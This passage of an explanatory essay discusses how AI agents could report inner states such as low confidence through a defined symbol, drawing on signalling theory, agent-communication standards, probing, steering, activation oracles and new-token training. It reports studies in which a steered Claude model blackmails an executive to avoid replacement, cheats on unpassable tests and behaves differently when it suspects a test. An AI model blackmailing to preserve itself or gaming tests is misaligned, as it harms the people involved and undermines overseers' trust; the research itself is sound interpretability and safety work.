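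Jones then trains Dick by encouraging him to say that he is thinking about lunch when his behaviour shows it, and discouraging him from saying so at other times. Eventually Dick can give reliable reports without watching his own behaviour. He now has a special way of using a word that began in a public theory, because he can use it to report his thoughts directly. Public evidence still counts, so others can sometimes correct him.

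This is close to a training procedure for ZUV. Researchers form a theory of a condition inside A, find evidence for it, and reward A for emitting ZUV when the evidence shows that the condition is present. They can use A's activations as evidence, which is an advantage over Jones, who could observe only behaviour.

The story also shows how such training may go wrong. Jones rewards Dick for saying the right thing at the right time, and Dick might manage this by noticing how he is behaving. A could likewise learn to emit ZUV by rereading its own hesitant text, and its reports would be correct as long as the text showed its low confidence. To rule this out, the training has to include cases in which A's confidence is low but its text doesn't show it.

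### Conventions between a sender and a receiver

So far the arguments concern the speaker. A language also needs a listener, and the two may attach different conditions to one symbol. Davies (1986), in *Some Relations between Semantically Coupled Languages and Machines*, gives a simple notation for this. A condition *C* is a set of the states a machine could be in. One function, *e*, takes conditions to expressions, and another, *d*, takes expressions back to conditions. Davies keeps them separate because what a word brings to mind may differ from everything one would use it to describe. A condition survives the round trip if

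*d*(*e*(*C*)) = *C*

His example is a machine with four states, one for each suit of cards. If it encodes "club" as "Black" but decodes "Black" as "club or spade", the condition doesn't survive. Every agent has its own *e* and *d*, so for ZUV we would want B's decoding of A's symbol to return A's condition:

*d*_B(*e*_A(*C*)) = *C*

The match doesn't have to be perfect. Davies suggests that two agents can communicate smoothly if the cases on which they differ seldom come up. Suppose A emits ZUV when its confidence is below 90%, and B takes ZUV to mean that A's confidence is below 50%. They will communicate well if A's confidence is nearly always either above 90% or below 50%, and badly if it is usually around 70%.

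The notation describes a match between sender and receiver but doesn't explain what would produce or maintain it. David Lewis explained this in *Convention* (1969), using what are now called signalling games. His example is the arrangement behind Paul Revere's ride in 1775, in which one lantern in the church tower meant the British were coming by land and two meant by sea. The opposite code would have worked just as well, as long as the sexton and Revere both used it. Once they shared a code, neither had a reason to depart from it alone.

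In the game for ZUV, A's confidence is low in 20% of cases and high in the rest. A sees which it is and either adds ZUV to its message or adds nothing. B sees only the message and either searches again or copies the date. Both score 1 if B searches when A's confidence is low or copies when it is high, and 0 otherwise. A has four strategies (always ZUV, never ZUV, ZUV when low, ZUV when high) and B also has four, which makes 16 pairs. Only two pairs score 1 every time. In one, A adds ZUV when its confidence is low, and B searches only when it sees ZUV. In the other, A adds ZUV when its confidence is high, and B copies only when it sees ZUV. Lewis calls such a pair a signalling system, and on his account ZUV's meaning is just its role in whichever system the agents have settled on.

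Agents can also settle on a worse arrangement, in which A never emits ZUV and B always copies. They then score 0.8 on average. A can't improve the score alone because B would ignore the symbol, and B can't because searching every time would score 0.2. Two agents that start this way may never develop a working symbol. Researchers have run games like this with neural networks to see which arrangements the networks reach.

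Lewis's account doesn't require A to have a mind, and the meaning it gives ZUV is public. But that meaning depends on how the agents are scored, and most practical systems score them on whether their reports are correct. Suppose that 20 of A's 100 dates are wrong. A has low confidence in 20 dates, 12 of them wrong. Another 20 dates, partly overlapping with these, concern obscure bridges, and 15 of those are wrong. If A emits ZUV when its confidence is low, the symbol correctly separates wrong dates from right ones in 84 cases (12 wrong dates marked and 72 right dates left unmarked). If A emits it for obscure bridges, it does so in 90 cases. Agents scored on correct dates will therefore tend to use ZUV to mean "obscure bridge". For the game to give ZUV the meaning "A's confidence is low", the score has to depend on A's confidence.

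Lewis noticed a further ambiguity. When a signal always leads to one action, we could translate it as a statement ("my confidence is low") or as an instruction ("search again"). It becomes more like a statement when the receiver can choose how to respond. If B searches again on seeing ZUV, another agent warns the user, and a third asks a larger model, all three are responding to the same condition, which is the one ZUV indicates.

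### What "inform" required of its sender

Engineers faced these questions in the 1990s, when they tried to give software agents a common language. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey et al., 2026) describes the two main attempts, KQML and ACL, as forerunners of today's protocols. KQML wrapped each message in a "performative", such as *ask* or *tell*, which marked the kind of act it was. ACL, from a standards body called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), gave each message fields for the sender, receiver and content, and defined each type of act in formal logic.

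The simplest act is *inform*. Write Bel(A, *p*) for "A believes *p*", and Opinion(B, *p*) for "B already believes *p*, disbelieves it, or leans one way". In FIPA's definition, A may inform B that *p* only if

Bel(A, *p*) and not Bel(A, Opinion(B, *p*))

and the effect that A must intend is

Bel(B, *p*)

Let *p* be "the bridge opened in 1932". To send this as an *inform*, A must believe the date, must not believe that B already has a view on it, and must intend B to believe it. B may still not believe it, since B is free to distrust A. In our example A's confidence is low, so the first condition fails and A shouldn't send the message.

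A could send a different message. FIPA's logic includes an operator, written here as Unc(A, *p*), which means that A is uncertain of *p* but thinks it more likely than not. If A leans towards 1932, it can inform B of Unc(A, *p*), which means very nearly the same as "1932 ZUV". So a standard for reporting an agent's own doubt existed decades ago, at least as a specification.

It worked on paper because FIPA's logic assumed the difficult part, which is that agents are always right about their own mental attitudes. An agent is uncertain of *p* exactly when it believes that it is uncertain of *p*, so it can lie about its doubt but can't be mistaken about it. The small vision-language model that Ferdous tested wrote nearly the same confidence number each time, and it would break this rule if we treat that number as what the model believes about itself.

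Munindar Singh, a computer scientist, objected to the whole approach in 1998. If the meaning of a message depends on the sender's beliefs and intentions, an outsider has to know those to judge whether the sender has followed the standard. Singh argued that nobody can discover them for an arbitrary agent. Suppose one agent tells another that it is raining. Most agents have no part of their program labelled "beliefs" where we could look for "raining", and two agents with identical lists of beliefs might behave quite differently because the rest of their code differs. Without a list, anyone can claim anything about what the agent believes, and a designer could offer as proof of compliance a comment in the code saying that the program is correct.

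The conditions also ruled out useful messages. After a negotiation, one agent may want to repeat "so the price is $5" to close the deal. FIPA's *inform* would forbid this, because the sender knows that the other agent already believes it. The languages also offered few ways to express feelings. Singh listed seven kinds of communicative act that a language needs, including expressives, which convey emotions and evaluations. He noted that KQML and the draft FIPA standard offered only statements and requests, and he expected expressives to matter more once "emotional agents" became common.

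Singh's objection is now somewhat weaker for language models, because researchers can measure a model's confidence, change it and watch the model's behaviour change. This is far better evidence than a label in the code. But he was mainly concerned with agents from different builders, and the difficulty there is much the same, because a company that receives ZUV from another company's agent usually can't inspect the model that sent it.

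### Verifying the sender, or holding it to a promise

Michael Wooldridge, also writing in 1998, tried to say exactly what checking would involve. Let π be the agent's program, let ⟦π⟧ be a logical description of what that program does, and let *c* be the condition that the standard attaches to a message. The agent complies if the condition follows from the description:

⟦π⟧ ⊨ *c*

A language is verifiable, in Wooldridge's sense, if an independent observer can find out whether this holds. He saw two obstacles. First, there was no generally accepted way to derive statements about beliefs and intentions from an ordinary program. Second, even with such a method, verification may be too hard, because in some logics no procedure can settle every question about what follows from what.

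One way around the first obstacle is to use a notion that is defined in terms of the program. Theorists of distributed computing already had such a definition for knowledge. An agent knows *p* if *p* is true in every possible situation in which the agent's internal state is the same as it is now. An observer with the program can work out whether an agent knows *p*, at least for small systems.

Under this definition, however, an agent counts as knowing too much about its own states. A's confidence is part of A's internal state, so it is the same in every situation where that internal state is the same. A therefore always knows how confident it is, by definition, just as FIPA's agents always know that they are uncertain. Neither logic shows whether A's confidence affects what A writes, which is the main thing we want to know for ZUV.

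Singh preferred to define messages by the public commitments they create. If A informs B that the bridge opened in 1932, A becomes answerable to B for the date being correct, whatever A believed at the time. Anyone with the message log and a reliable source for the date can check whether A kept its commitment. Singh compared this to an auction, where a bidder owes the price even if they never meant to pay.

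This also answers an argument in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, which holds that words have many possible interpretations, that only the speaker's intentions can select the right one, and that language models have no such intentions. At the auction, the rules select the right interpretation, and a published dictionary could do the same for ZUV.

If sending ZUV only meant that A declines to vouch for the date, B could act on the message but wouldn't learn A's inner state. An agent could withhold its guarantee because of company policy, for example. To keep the state in the definition, A has to commit to the claim that anyone who examines the activations recorded when it answered will find that its confidence was low. A's developer would have to store those activations and let an auditor see them. The commitment makes A's owner answerable for the report, but someone still has to examine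 the activations to check it.

Current agent protocols don't specify what would make a symbol mean a state. Sander and colleagues compared nine of them by whom an agent communicates with, the form of the content, whether the exchange is remembered, how agents find each other, and how flexible the message formats are. None of these features concerns what must be true of an agent before it sends a message. A developer could send ZUV over such a protocol but would have to define it separately.

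### An entry for ZUV

The working standard that comes out of these arguments is that a symbol's meaning must be fixed by something people can check apart from the speaker's say-so. For a symbol that names an own state, the check has to reach the state itself, because checking only the answer turns ZUV into a warning about answers. The entry for ZUV could then read as follows:

- **Condition:** the named probe, applied to A's activations at the line break after the answer, gives a confidence below 50%.
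- **Correct use:** A adds ZUV when this condition holds and at no other time, whether or not the answer is right.
- **What B may conclude:** that A's confidence in this answer was below 50%. B may not conclude that the answer is wrong or that A feels anything.
- **Who checks:** A's developer stores the activations, and an outside auditor compares a random sample of them with the messages.

A can now use ZUV incorrectly, and someone other than A can show the error. The entry also depends heavily on the probe measuring A's confidence. If the probe instead responds to the difficulty of the question, A could follow the dictionary perfectly and still misinform B.

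## Finding the states inside a model

The entry for ZUV relies on a probe, so somebody has to build that probe and show that it measures A's confidence and not something that usually accompanies it. The fullest published example of this procedure concerns emotions. When Sofroniew and colleagues looked for desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5, they built a vector from contrasting texts, tested it as a probe, and then added it to the running model to see whether the model behaved differently.

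### Locating desperation in Claude

The texts should differ in the state and in as little else as possible. The researchers had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, which gave them 1,200 stories about desperate characters and 1,200 about calm ones on the same topics. For ZUV, a developer would need high-confidence and low-confidence answers from A to questions of similar difficulty. Otherwise the probe may learn to detect hard questions instead.

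The researchers then obtained the vector *v* for desperation by the usual subtraction, using activations from each story's 50th token onwards, since the emotion should be apparent by then. This vector can still contain things that have nothing to do with emotion. To reduce them, the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral text and found the directions *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on that accounted for half the variation in its activations. They then removed the part of *v* that lay along each one (every *u* has length 1):

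*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u*₁)*u*₁ − (*v* · *u*₂)*u*₂ − …

The result works as a probe, because *h* · *v*′ is larger when the activation *h* points more towards desperation. It needs testing on new text, preferably text that doesn't name the emotion. In one test, a user cheerfully reports taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, raised the score for "terrified" in the later layers, so the probe wasn't just detecting frightening words.

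These findings are still only correlations. To test whether desperation affects behaviour, the researchers steered the model in a scenario where it plays a company's email assistant. The assistant learns that a new system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model attempted blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of an activation's typical size raised this to 72%, and subtracting it lowered it to zero. The researchers used an early version of the model because the released version was too aware of being tested to ever attempt blackmail in this scenario.

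They also gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering against desperation to about 70% with strong steering towards it. On one task, a moderate push towards desperation made the model cheat every time, yet its text showed no clear sign of desperation. A symbol would be most useful in a case like this, because B would have no other warning.

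Steering shows what a state does when researchers amplify it, but the states that arise in ordinary use may be weaker. The researchers therefore also compared six versions of the blackmail prompt without steering. The versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" scores before the model began its response. This is consistent with the steering results, though six versions is a small sample.

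A slight push towards anger increased blackmail, but a strong push reduced it, because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. A dictionary should therefore define a symbol by the state it stands for, without predicting behaviour.

### States that a model can put into words

A state language needs states that the model can report, but a state can affect behaviour even if the model can't report it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked directly for reportable states, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

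Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A small change to an activation *h* in a middle layer also changes the activations in the top layer, which determine the model's words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number at the top changes for a small change in each number of *h*. The researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts, and over the current and later positions in the text:

*J* = E[∂*h*_top / ∂*h*]

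They then put *Jh* through the model's usual last step, which scores every word in the vocabulary. The top-scoring words are the ones that *h* tends to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts. The method also assigns each word its own direction in activation space, which researchers can add, remove or swap.

For example, the model was asked to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

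The researchers also built concept vectors by the subtraction method and split each one into a combination of 16 word directions and a remainder. The word part made up only 6–7% of a typical vector's variance. They asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, then tried to change the answer by swapping one part or the other. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the word part, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

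The researchers chose these directions for their effect on words, so some connection with speech was guaranteed. But the size of the gap matters for ZUV, because a probe built from averages could get most of its accuracy from the large part of the vector that hardly affects what A reports. The developer should check that the reportable part also contains the information.

The same tool gives the best evidence here about a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In a version of the blackmail scenario, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens while the model was still reading. The researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments. The share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test then fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from none to 13 of 180. So the suspicion was one reason the model had not attempted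 blackmail, although in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

The basic lens works only for concepts that are a single token in the vocabulary. A developer could use it to find "unsure", but not a condition that has no short English name, which is the kind Hewitt and colleagues discussed when they argued for new words. The subtraction method or a sparse autoencoder would be a better way to look for those conditions.

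In both studies, Anthropic examined its own models, whose activations outsiders can't normally inspect. Two outside experts, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the second study was still changing while they discussed it with one of the researchers, partly in response to their questions.

### What can go wrong in the search

A model may contain information that it doesn't use for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish, and the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model was naming the language, naming a famous author who wrote in it, continuing the passage or checking it for a switch of language. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model, it called the language French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French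 sentence. An intervention that works when A answers questions about its confidence therefore may not work when A writes a report, so the developer has to run it in the task where A will use ZUV.

A very selective feature may also have little effect on a model's output. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". A sparse autoencoder found features that were strongly active for one name but not others. Removing one of them weakened the model's preference for the right name, but removing 15 at once left it correct on 98% of prompts. The most selective features also tended to have the least effect. This is one small, old model and a narrow task, but it's a good reason to choose a direction for ZUV by what happens when you change it.

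A probe's result also depends on the layer it reads. Sofroniew and colleagues compared statements that someone was feeling an emotion with statements that they were not. In early layers, the emotion word produced a similar score in both, but by the late layers the score for the negated statement had dropped almost to zero. A probe for doubt in an early layer might therefore respond when A writes "I have no doubts about 1932". Reading too late a layer is also a problem. In Gurnee and colleagues' measurements, the lens showed lasting, abstract content from roughly 38% to 92% of the way up the model, and mostly the next word after that. ZUV's entry should name a layer as well as a position in the text.

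With emotions, it is also unclear whose state a probe has found. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues in which the human and the assistant felt different emotions. They found one set of directions for the emotion of whoever was speaking and another, nearly unrelated set for the other party's emotion. Neither set was specific to the assistant, and the pattern held when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", so these directions don't mark an emotion as the assistant's own.

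A developer can partly avoid this problem by measuring only at A's own turns. Scores at the colon just before the assistant's response had a correlation of 0.87 with the emotional tone of that response, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. However, A may use its turn to write dialogue for an angry character. When the researchers searched transcripts from the model's training, most of the strong scores came from emotional text that the model was reading or had to write for the task.

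They also looked for a lasting mood. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters felt one of 15 emotions, sometimes while hiding it or talking about something else. The probe identified the emotion in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But its scores on ordinary documents were very low, and even the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. Instead of keeping a lasting mood, the model may work out the relevant emotion from earlier text when it is needed. On this evidence, a symbol could mean "desperation is affecting this response", but no one has yet found a lasting state that "I have been desperate all afternoon" could describe.

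Even where a state exists, there may be no natural boundary between it and similar states. The 171 emotion vectors vary mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotion is, and similar emotions have similar vectors. The researchers sorted them into ten sensible groups, but they also tried other numbers of groups. The distinction between "nervous" and "afraid" may come more from English than from the model.

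Some representations do have sharp boundaries. Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two country names in different proportions. In the early layers the activation changed smoothly with the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the layers it settled close to one country or the other. Confidence, however, comes in degrees, unlike the identity of a country. ZUV's designers chose its 50% threshold, and they could equally well choose three levels or send a number.

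The developer also can't simply copy the vector into another model. GPT-2 small has 768 numbers in each activation and larger models have thousands, so the vector may not fit. Even two models of the same size won't necessarily use the same direction for low confidence if their developers trained them separately. But Sofroniew and colleagues applied one set of vectors to Claude both before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. They assumed the vectors kept their meaning, and the results supported this. If A and B are versions of one model, they can probably share a probe. Otherwise each needs its own, and the developer has to match the two states by their effects, for example by checking that both make an agent more likely to decline a question.

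The hardest problem is that nobody has an independent record of which state the model was in. The labels on the emotion stories show only which emotion the researchers asked the model to write about. For confidence, the developer could label A's answers by the probability A gave them or by whether they were right, but earlier examples showed that either can differ from the model's internal state. The best available substitute is agreement between imperfect measures, such as a probe, the output probabilities and how often A declines when it has the option.

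### Activation oracles

A second model can also be used to read the activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer written questions about another model's activations. A developer could ask such a model "Is the assistant unsure of the date?" without building a new probe. A related tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns an activation into a description and then tries to rebuild the activation from that description.

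To use an oracle, the developer records some of A's activations and puts placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, one for each. At a placeholder, the oracle's own activation *r* becomes

*r* + ‖*r*‖ · *h* / ‖*h*‖

where ‖*r*‖ is the length of *r*. A's activation *h* thus supplies only a direction, which the formula scales to the length of *r*. The oracle learns to use this input from about a million examples of simple tasks, such as answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying texts and predicting nearby words.

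Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models with known secrets, so they could check the oracles' answers. In one test, developers had trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of inspecting the model's internals. Oracles matched or beat the best alternative of any kind on three of four auditing tasks. These tasks concerned hidden words, facts and training, so they don't show that an oracle can recognise doubt or desperation. Each oracle also began as a copy of the model it reads, so the results are weak evidence that an oracle could read an unrelated model.

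An oracle usually gives an answer whether or not it has good grounds for one. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five ways of estimating how far to trust it. They tested four oracles on the secret-word game, with 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. In one case, where the secret word was "blue", the oracle rated both a right answer and a wrong one at 100%. Asking the question 20 times and counting how often each answer came back gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. The choice of layer mattered here too. One oracle's accuracy was 6% with activations from halfway up the model and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way up.

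The most accurate method was to give the oracle the 20 possible words and compare the probability it assigned to each. This suits a state language, because the dictionary already lists the possible answers. But this method always selects an answer from the list, so the list should include "none of these".

Training an oracle further on the particular agent it will monitor can make it less accurate. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained oracles on those models' activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word. A simple probe could still find the word inside the oracle, so the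 information was in the oracle but missing from its answers. The differences were smaller for models that refused to discuss their secret at all.

If this carries over from secret words to states, an oracle trained on an agent that nearly always suspects a test could stop reporting that suspicion. The developer should keep a second oracle that was not trained on the agent's activations and compare the two oracles' reports.

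### A first list of states

A state belongs on the first list if researchers can measure it at a specific place in the model, changing it changes what the model does, and B could use the information. Three candidates meet these conditions reasonably well.

| State | Where to measure it | What to rule out | What B could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in the answer just given | At the line break after the answer, in the middle layers | A hard question, or a doubtful character in the text | Check the answer |
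| Suspicion that the task is artificial | In the middle layers, while A reads the task | A task that involves real fiction or simulations | Treat A's good behaviour as weaker evidence of how it acts outside tests |
| Desperation while working | About two thirds of the way up, on A's own turns | Emotional text that A is quoting or writing to order | Inspect the work for shortcuts |

The evidence for low confidence comes mainly from Gemma 3 27B, where Kumaran, Daw and colleagues changed how often the model declined to answer, and the evidence for the other two states comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer working with any other model would have to repeat the search, and might not find all three.

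The next state could be suspicion that a web page is malicious. Gurnee and colleagues gave another Claude model, Opus 4.5, invented search results about its maker. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", and the model left the results out of its answer without saying why. B would want to know about that suspicion. But this is a single case, and the researchers didn't report removing those directions to see whether the answer changed, so suspicion doesn't yet meet the second condition.

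The list has no separate symbols for 171 emotions, because many of them overlap, and none for moods. It also has no symbol for what a state feels like. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the strongest word directions from part of the middle layers made Claude's accounts of its own experience detached and mechanical. But its descriptions of other people's experiences, such as someone opening a letter from a person they hadn't heard from in years, became flat in the same way. Those directions affect how the model writes about anyone's experience, so a symbol attached to them wouldn't refer specifically to A's own.

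## Attaching new words to those states

Once a developer can measure low confidence in A, the next step is to connect ZUV to that state. A model reads a token through its embedding, which is a list of numbers. When the model writes, it uses a second list, the token's output row, to calculate how likely that token is to come next. (Some models use one list for both.) An agent therefore needs an embedding to read ZUV and an output row to write it. The best-studied way of adding words trains only the embedding. Researchers have also trained models to report what is going on inside them, but in ordinary English.

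### Teaching a frozen model to read a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed the method, called neologism learning, in their argument for new words. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested it in detail in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They add a token to a trained model's vocabulary and set its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, to a copy of an unrelated word's, such as "single". They then train only that embedding and freeze the rest of the model.

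Each training example has a question with a request attached, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~short answer." It also has a chosen answer, which shows the intended quality, and a rejected answer, which is what the model would normally write. The researchers write the new token as "~short" for their own convenience, since the model receives only the embedding, not the spelling. No example explains the word, so the model has to learn its meaning from the kind of answer that follows it.

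Let *e* be the new embedding, *x* the question with its request, *y*⁺ the chosen answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one. Training looks for the embedding with the lowest average loss *L* over the examples:

min over *e* of E[*L*(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻)]

Write Δ⁺ for how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer, compared with the model at the start, and Δ⁻ for the same change in the rejected answer. Then

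*L* = −log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)) − log σ(βΔ⁺)

where σ is the same squeezing function as in a linear probe and β is a fixed positive number. The first term shrinks as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. Training could achieve that by making both answers less likely, so the second term rewards raising the chosen answer itself. At the start both changes are zero and *L* is 1.39. If β is 0.2, and training raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 10 and lowers the rejected answer's by 5, *L* falls to 0.18. (Hewitt and colleagues' printed formula has a plus sign where this comparison needs a minus. The minus appears in Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, who repeated the method on another model.)

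The main experiment used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and seven new words. They stood for answers that were long, short, a single sentence, full of the word "like", flattering, refusals, or wrong. For each word, the researchers sampled answers to 700 questions three times, which gave 2,100 training examples, and they tested the word on 100 other questions. They measured how much of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training answers the word closed:

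(score with the word − usual score) / (training score − usual score)

For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2. The word closed 98% of that gap. The seven words averaged 92%, and only the word for long answers did badly, at 36%. Training with a simpler loss, which only made the chosen answers more likely, closed 70% of the gap on average.

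One list of numbers can therefore carry quite a lot of meaning into an otherwise unchanged model. But English can already name these qualities, so Park and colleagues also tested plain English instructions. On Mistral 7B, their new word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and the English instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the new word closed 69.2% and the English instruction 85.7%. A developer who can already describe a condition briefly and precisely shouldn't expect a new word to help B understand it better.

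### Asking the model what its new word means

After training, Gemma could partly describe the new words, even though no training example described them. Hewitt and colleagues call this self-verbalization. When asked about the word for wrong answers, Gemma wrote that such answers had "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". This would be useful for a state language because a developer could ask A what it took ZUV to mean.

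The description might also be confabulation, so Hewitt and colleagues tested it by replacing the new word in the request with the model's description and measuring whether the answers changed in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. To get a full description, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger Google model, condense the replies into one instruction. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 25% for the first synonym that Gemma gave.

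The 83% probably overstates how well Gemma knew what the words meant. Gemma's replies sometimes displayed the behaviour instead of describing it, and Gemini could have worked out the instruction from those replies. The researchers suspect this happened with the word for overusing "like". Plug-in evaluation also measures only the size of an effect, so a high score doesn't show that a description is accurate. The instruction for wrong answers scored 127%, meaning it made Gemma more wrong than the training answers were, but it did so partly by telling Gemma to reply with a random word or a string of characters, whereas the researchers had asked for factually wrong or flawed answers.

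As synonyms for the "like" word, Gemma offered "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". These are unrelated to "like" but are good synonyms for "single", the word whose embedding the new word had started from. Gemma may have been describing what was left of that starting point. A developer should therefore start ZUV from a word unrelated to doubt, because if ZUV started as a copy of "unsure", A could explain it perfectly before learning anything.

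### The word "lack"

When the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the single-sentence word, it replied, incorrectly, that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "no", "absence" and "lack". The researchers then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, without the new word, and the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma listed three ingredients and told the reader to repeat. The effect was even stronger in Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been trained on the new word. Its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

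Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has the same effect on models as the new one, although people wouldn't expect it to. Hardly anyone who wanted a brief answer would ask for it this way, even if one can invent a connection afterwards (an answer that lacks things is short). The experiment is weak evidence that machines in general share a vocabulary. It was informal, and both models come from Google, so they may have learned the association from similar training data.

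An English label may have unintended effects even if everyone knows what it means. If a developer labelled a state LACK_OF_CONFIDENCE, B might start writing shorter reports whenever it saw the label, and nobody reading the log would see why. The developer can easily check for such effects by putting the proposed label into B's input before giving B any definition, then measuring what changes. Invented words need the same check, since B will read an unfamiliar string as a sequence of familiar pieces unless the developer adds it as a single token.

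### Combining and negating new words

A state language needs rules for combining symbols, so it matters whether separately learned words work together. In Park and colleagues' test, they often didn't. When one request contained both words, the word for short answers still closed 84.5% of its gap, but the word for children's answers closed only 23.4%, down from 69.2%.

Training new words in combination helps. Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together, one for short answers, one for answers with more numbers, and one for answers to which a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. Some training examples called for two or three of these qualities at once. On test requests for all three, the combined success rate (a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of the three is low) was 0.48 with the new words, compared with 0.39 with five examples in the prompt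 instead. The advantage came from the third quality, which is hard to convey by example. For short answers with more numbers, the five examples did slightly better than the new words.

The results on negation are weaker than they look. Requests for "not" a given quality scored 76% after training on a single phrasing and 89% after training on sixteen, some of them negated. The researchers calculated these scores by subtracting the share of the gap closed from 100%, so a model that ignored the whole request and answered as usual would score 100%. The scores do show that "not" weakens a new word's effect.

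For ZUV, this means the training examples should include "ZUV year" and "ZUV bridge". The developer can leave out some other combinations and test whether the agents still handle them.

### From reading a word to writing it

All the words so far are used to request a kind of answer, as in "Give me a ~short answer", whereas "1932 ZUV" reports a state that A is already in. Hewitt and colleagues also prevent the model from producing the new tokens. Park and colleagues did not, and when they asked Mistral to describe the word for children's answers, it sometimes produced "Mutexpoitary" or "Poornessily". They suspect that these were attempts at the new word, which had never appeared in an answer during training.

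In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) train a model to produce a new word as well as read it. They aim to attach an unwanted behaviour to the word during training and then remove it, so that users can't call up the behaviour by typing the word. They give the word an embedding and an output row, both copied from those for "thing", and train only these two. The training material is about a thousand pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, but only one shows the behaviour. Some questions show the model an answer and ask it to name the behaviour, and the correct reply is the new word. Others ask whether an answer contains the behaviour or which of two answers contains more of it.

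*(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) similarly adds a new noun and its plural to the input and output sides of a frozen model that accepts images, then tests whether the model prefers the plural for a picture of several creatures. In both cases, the evidence for the right word is in what the model has been shown, whereas the evidence for ZUV would have to come from A's own activations.

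An output row can use that evidence, at least in principle. Let *h* be the top-layer activation at the point where the next token is due, and let *u* be ZUV's output row. In the standard design, the model gives ZUV the score *u* · *h* and the probability

*p*(ZUV) = exp(*u* · *h*) / Σᵥ exp(*u*ᵥ · *h*)

where the sum covers every token *v* in the vocabulary. Training *u* with everything else frozen is therefore much like training a linear probe on the top layer, except that the result decides what A writes. That would help to ground A's own use of the word, not just the researcher's.

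The output row can work only if the top layer contains the information at that moment. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues traced confidence through Gemma 3 27B when the model had been asked to rate its confidence. If nobody asks A about its confidence, the information may never reach the top layer in a form that *u* can detect. In that case, the developer will have to change the model itself.

Another method doesn't use inner states at all. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains an embedding for a new token on text about a thing, such as the Wikipedia article on the Eiffel Tower with the token in place of the name. A developer could do this with ZUV's dictionary entry, and A might then discuss ZUV fluently. But the training would have connected the word only to other words, as in Harnad's dictionary.

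### Training models to report injected concepts

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained a model to say when a concept had been injected into its activations and to name the concept. They made a vector for each of 500 concepts by taking the model's activation for a prompt such as "Tell me about London" and subtracting the average activation for 152 everyday words such as "table". They added the vector at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way up the model. For training, they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common technique that adjusts a small set of extra weights.

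Half the detection examples worked like this. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. The rest had random noise or no injection, and the model had to learn not to report a concept. Because the researchers injected each concept themselves, they had the independent record that is missing for states that arise naturally.

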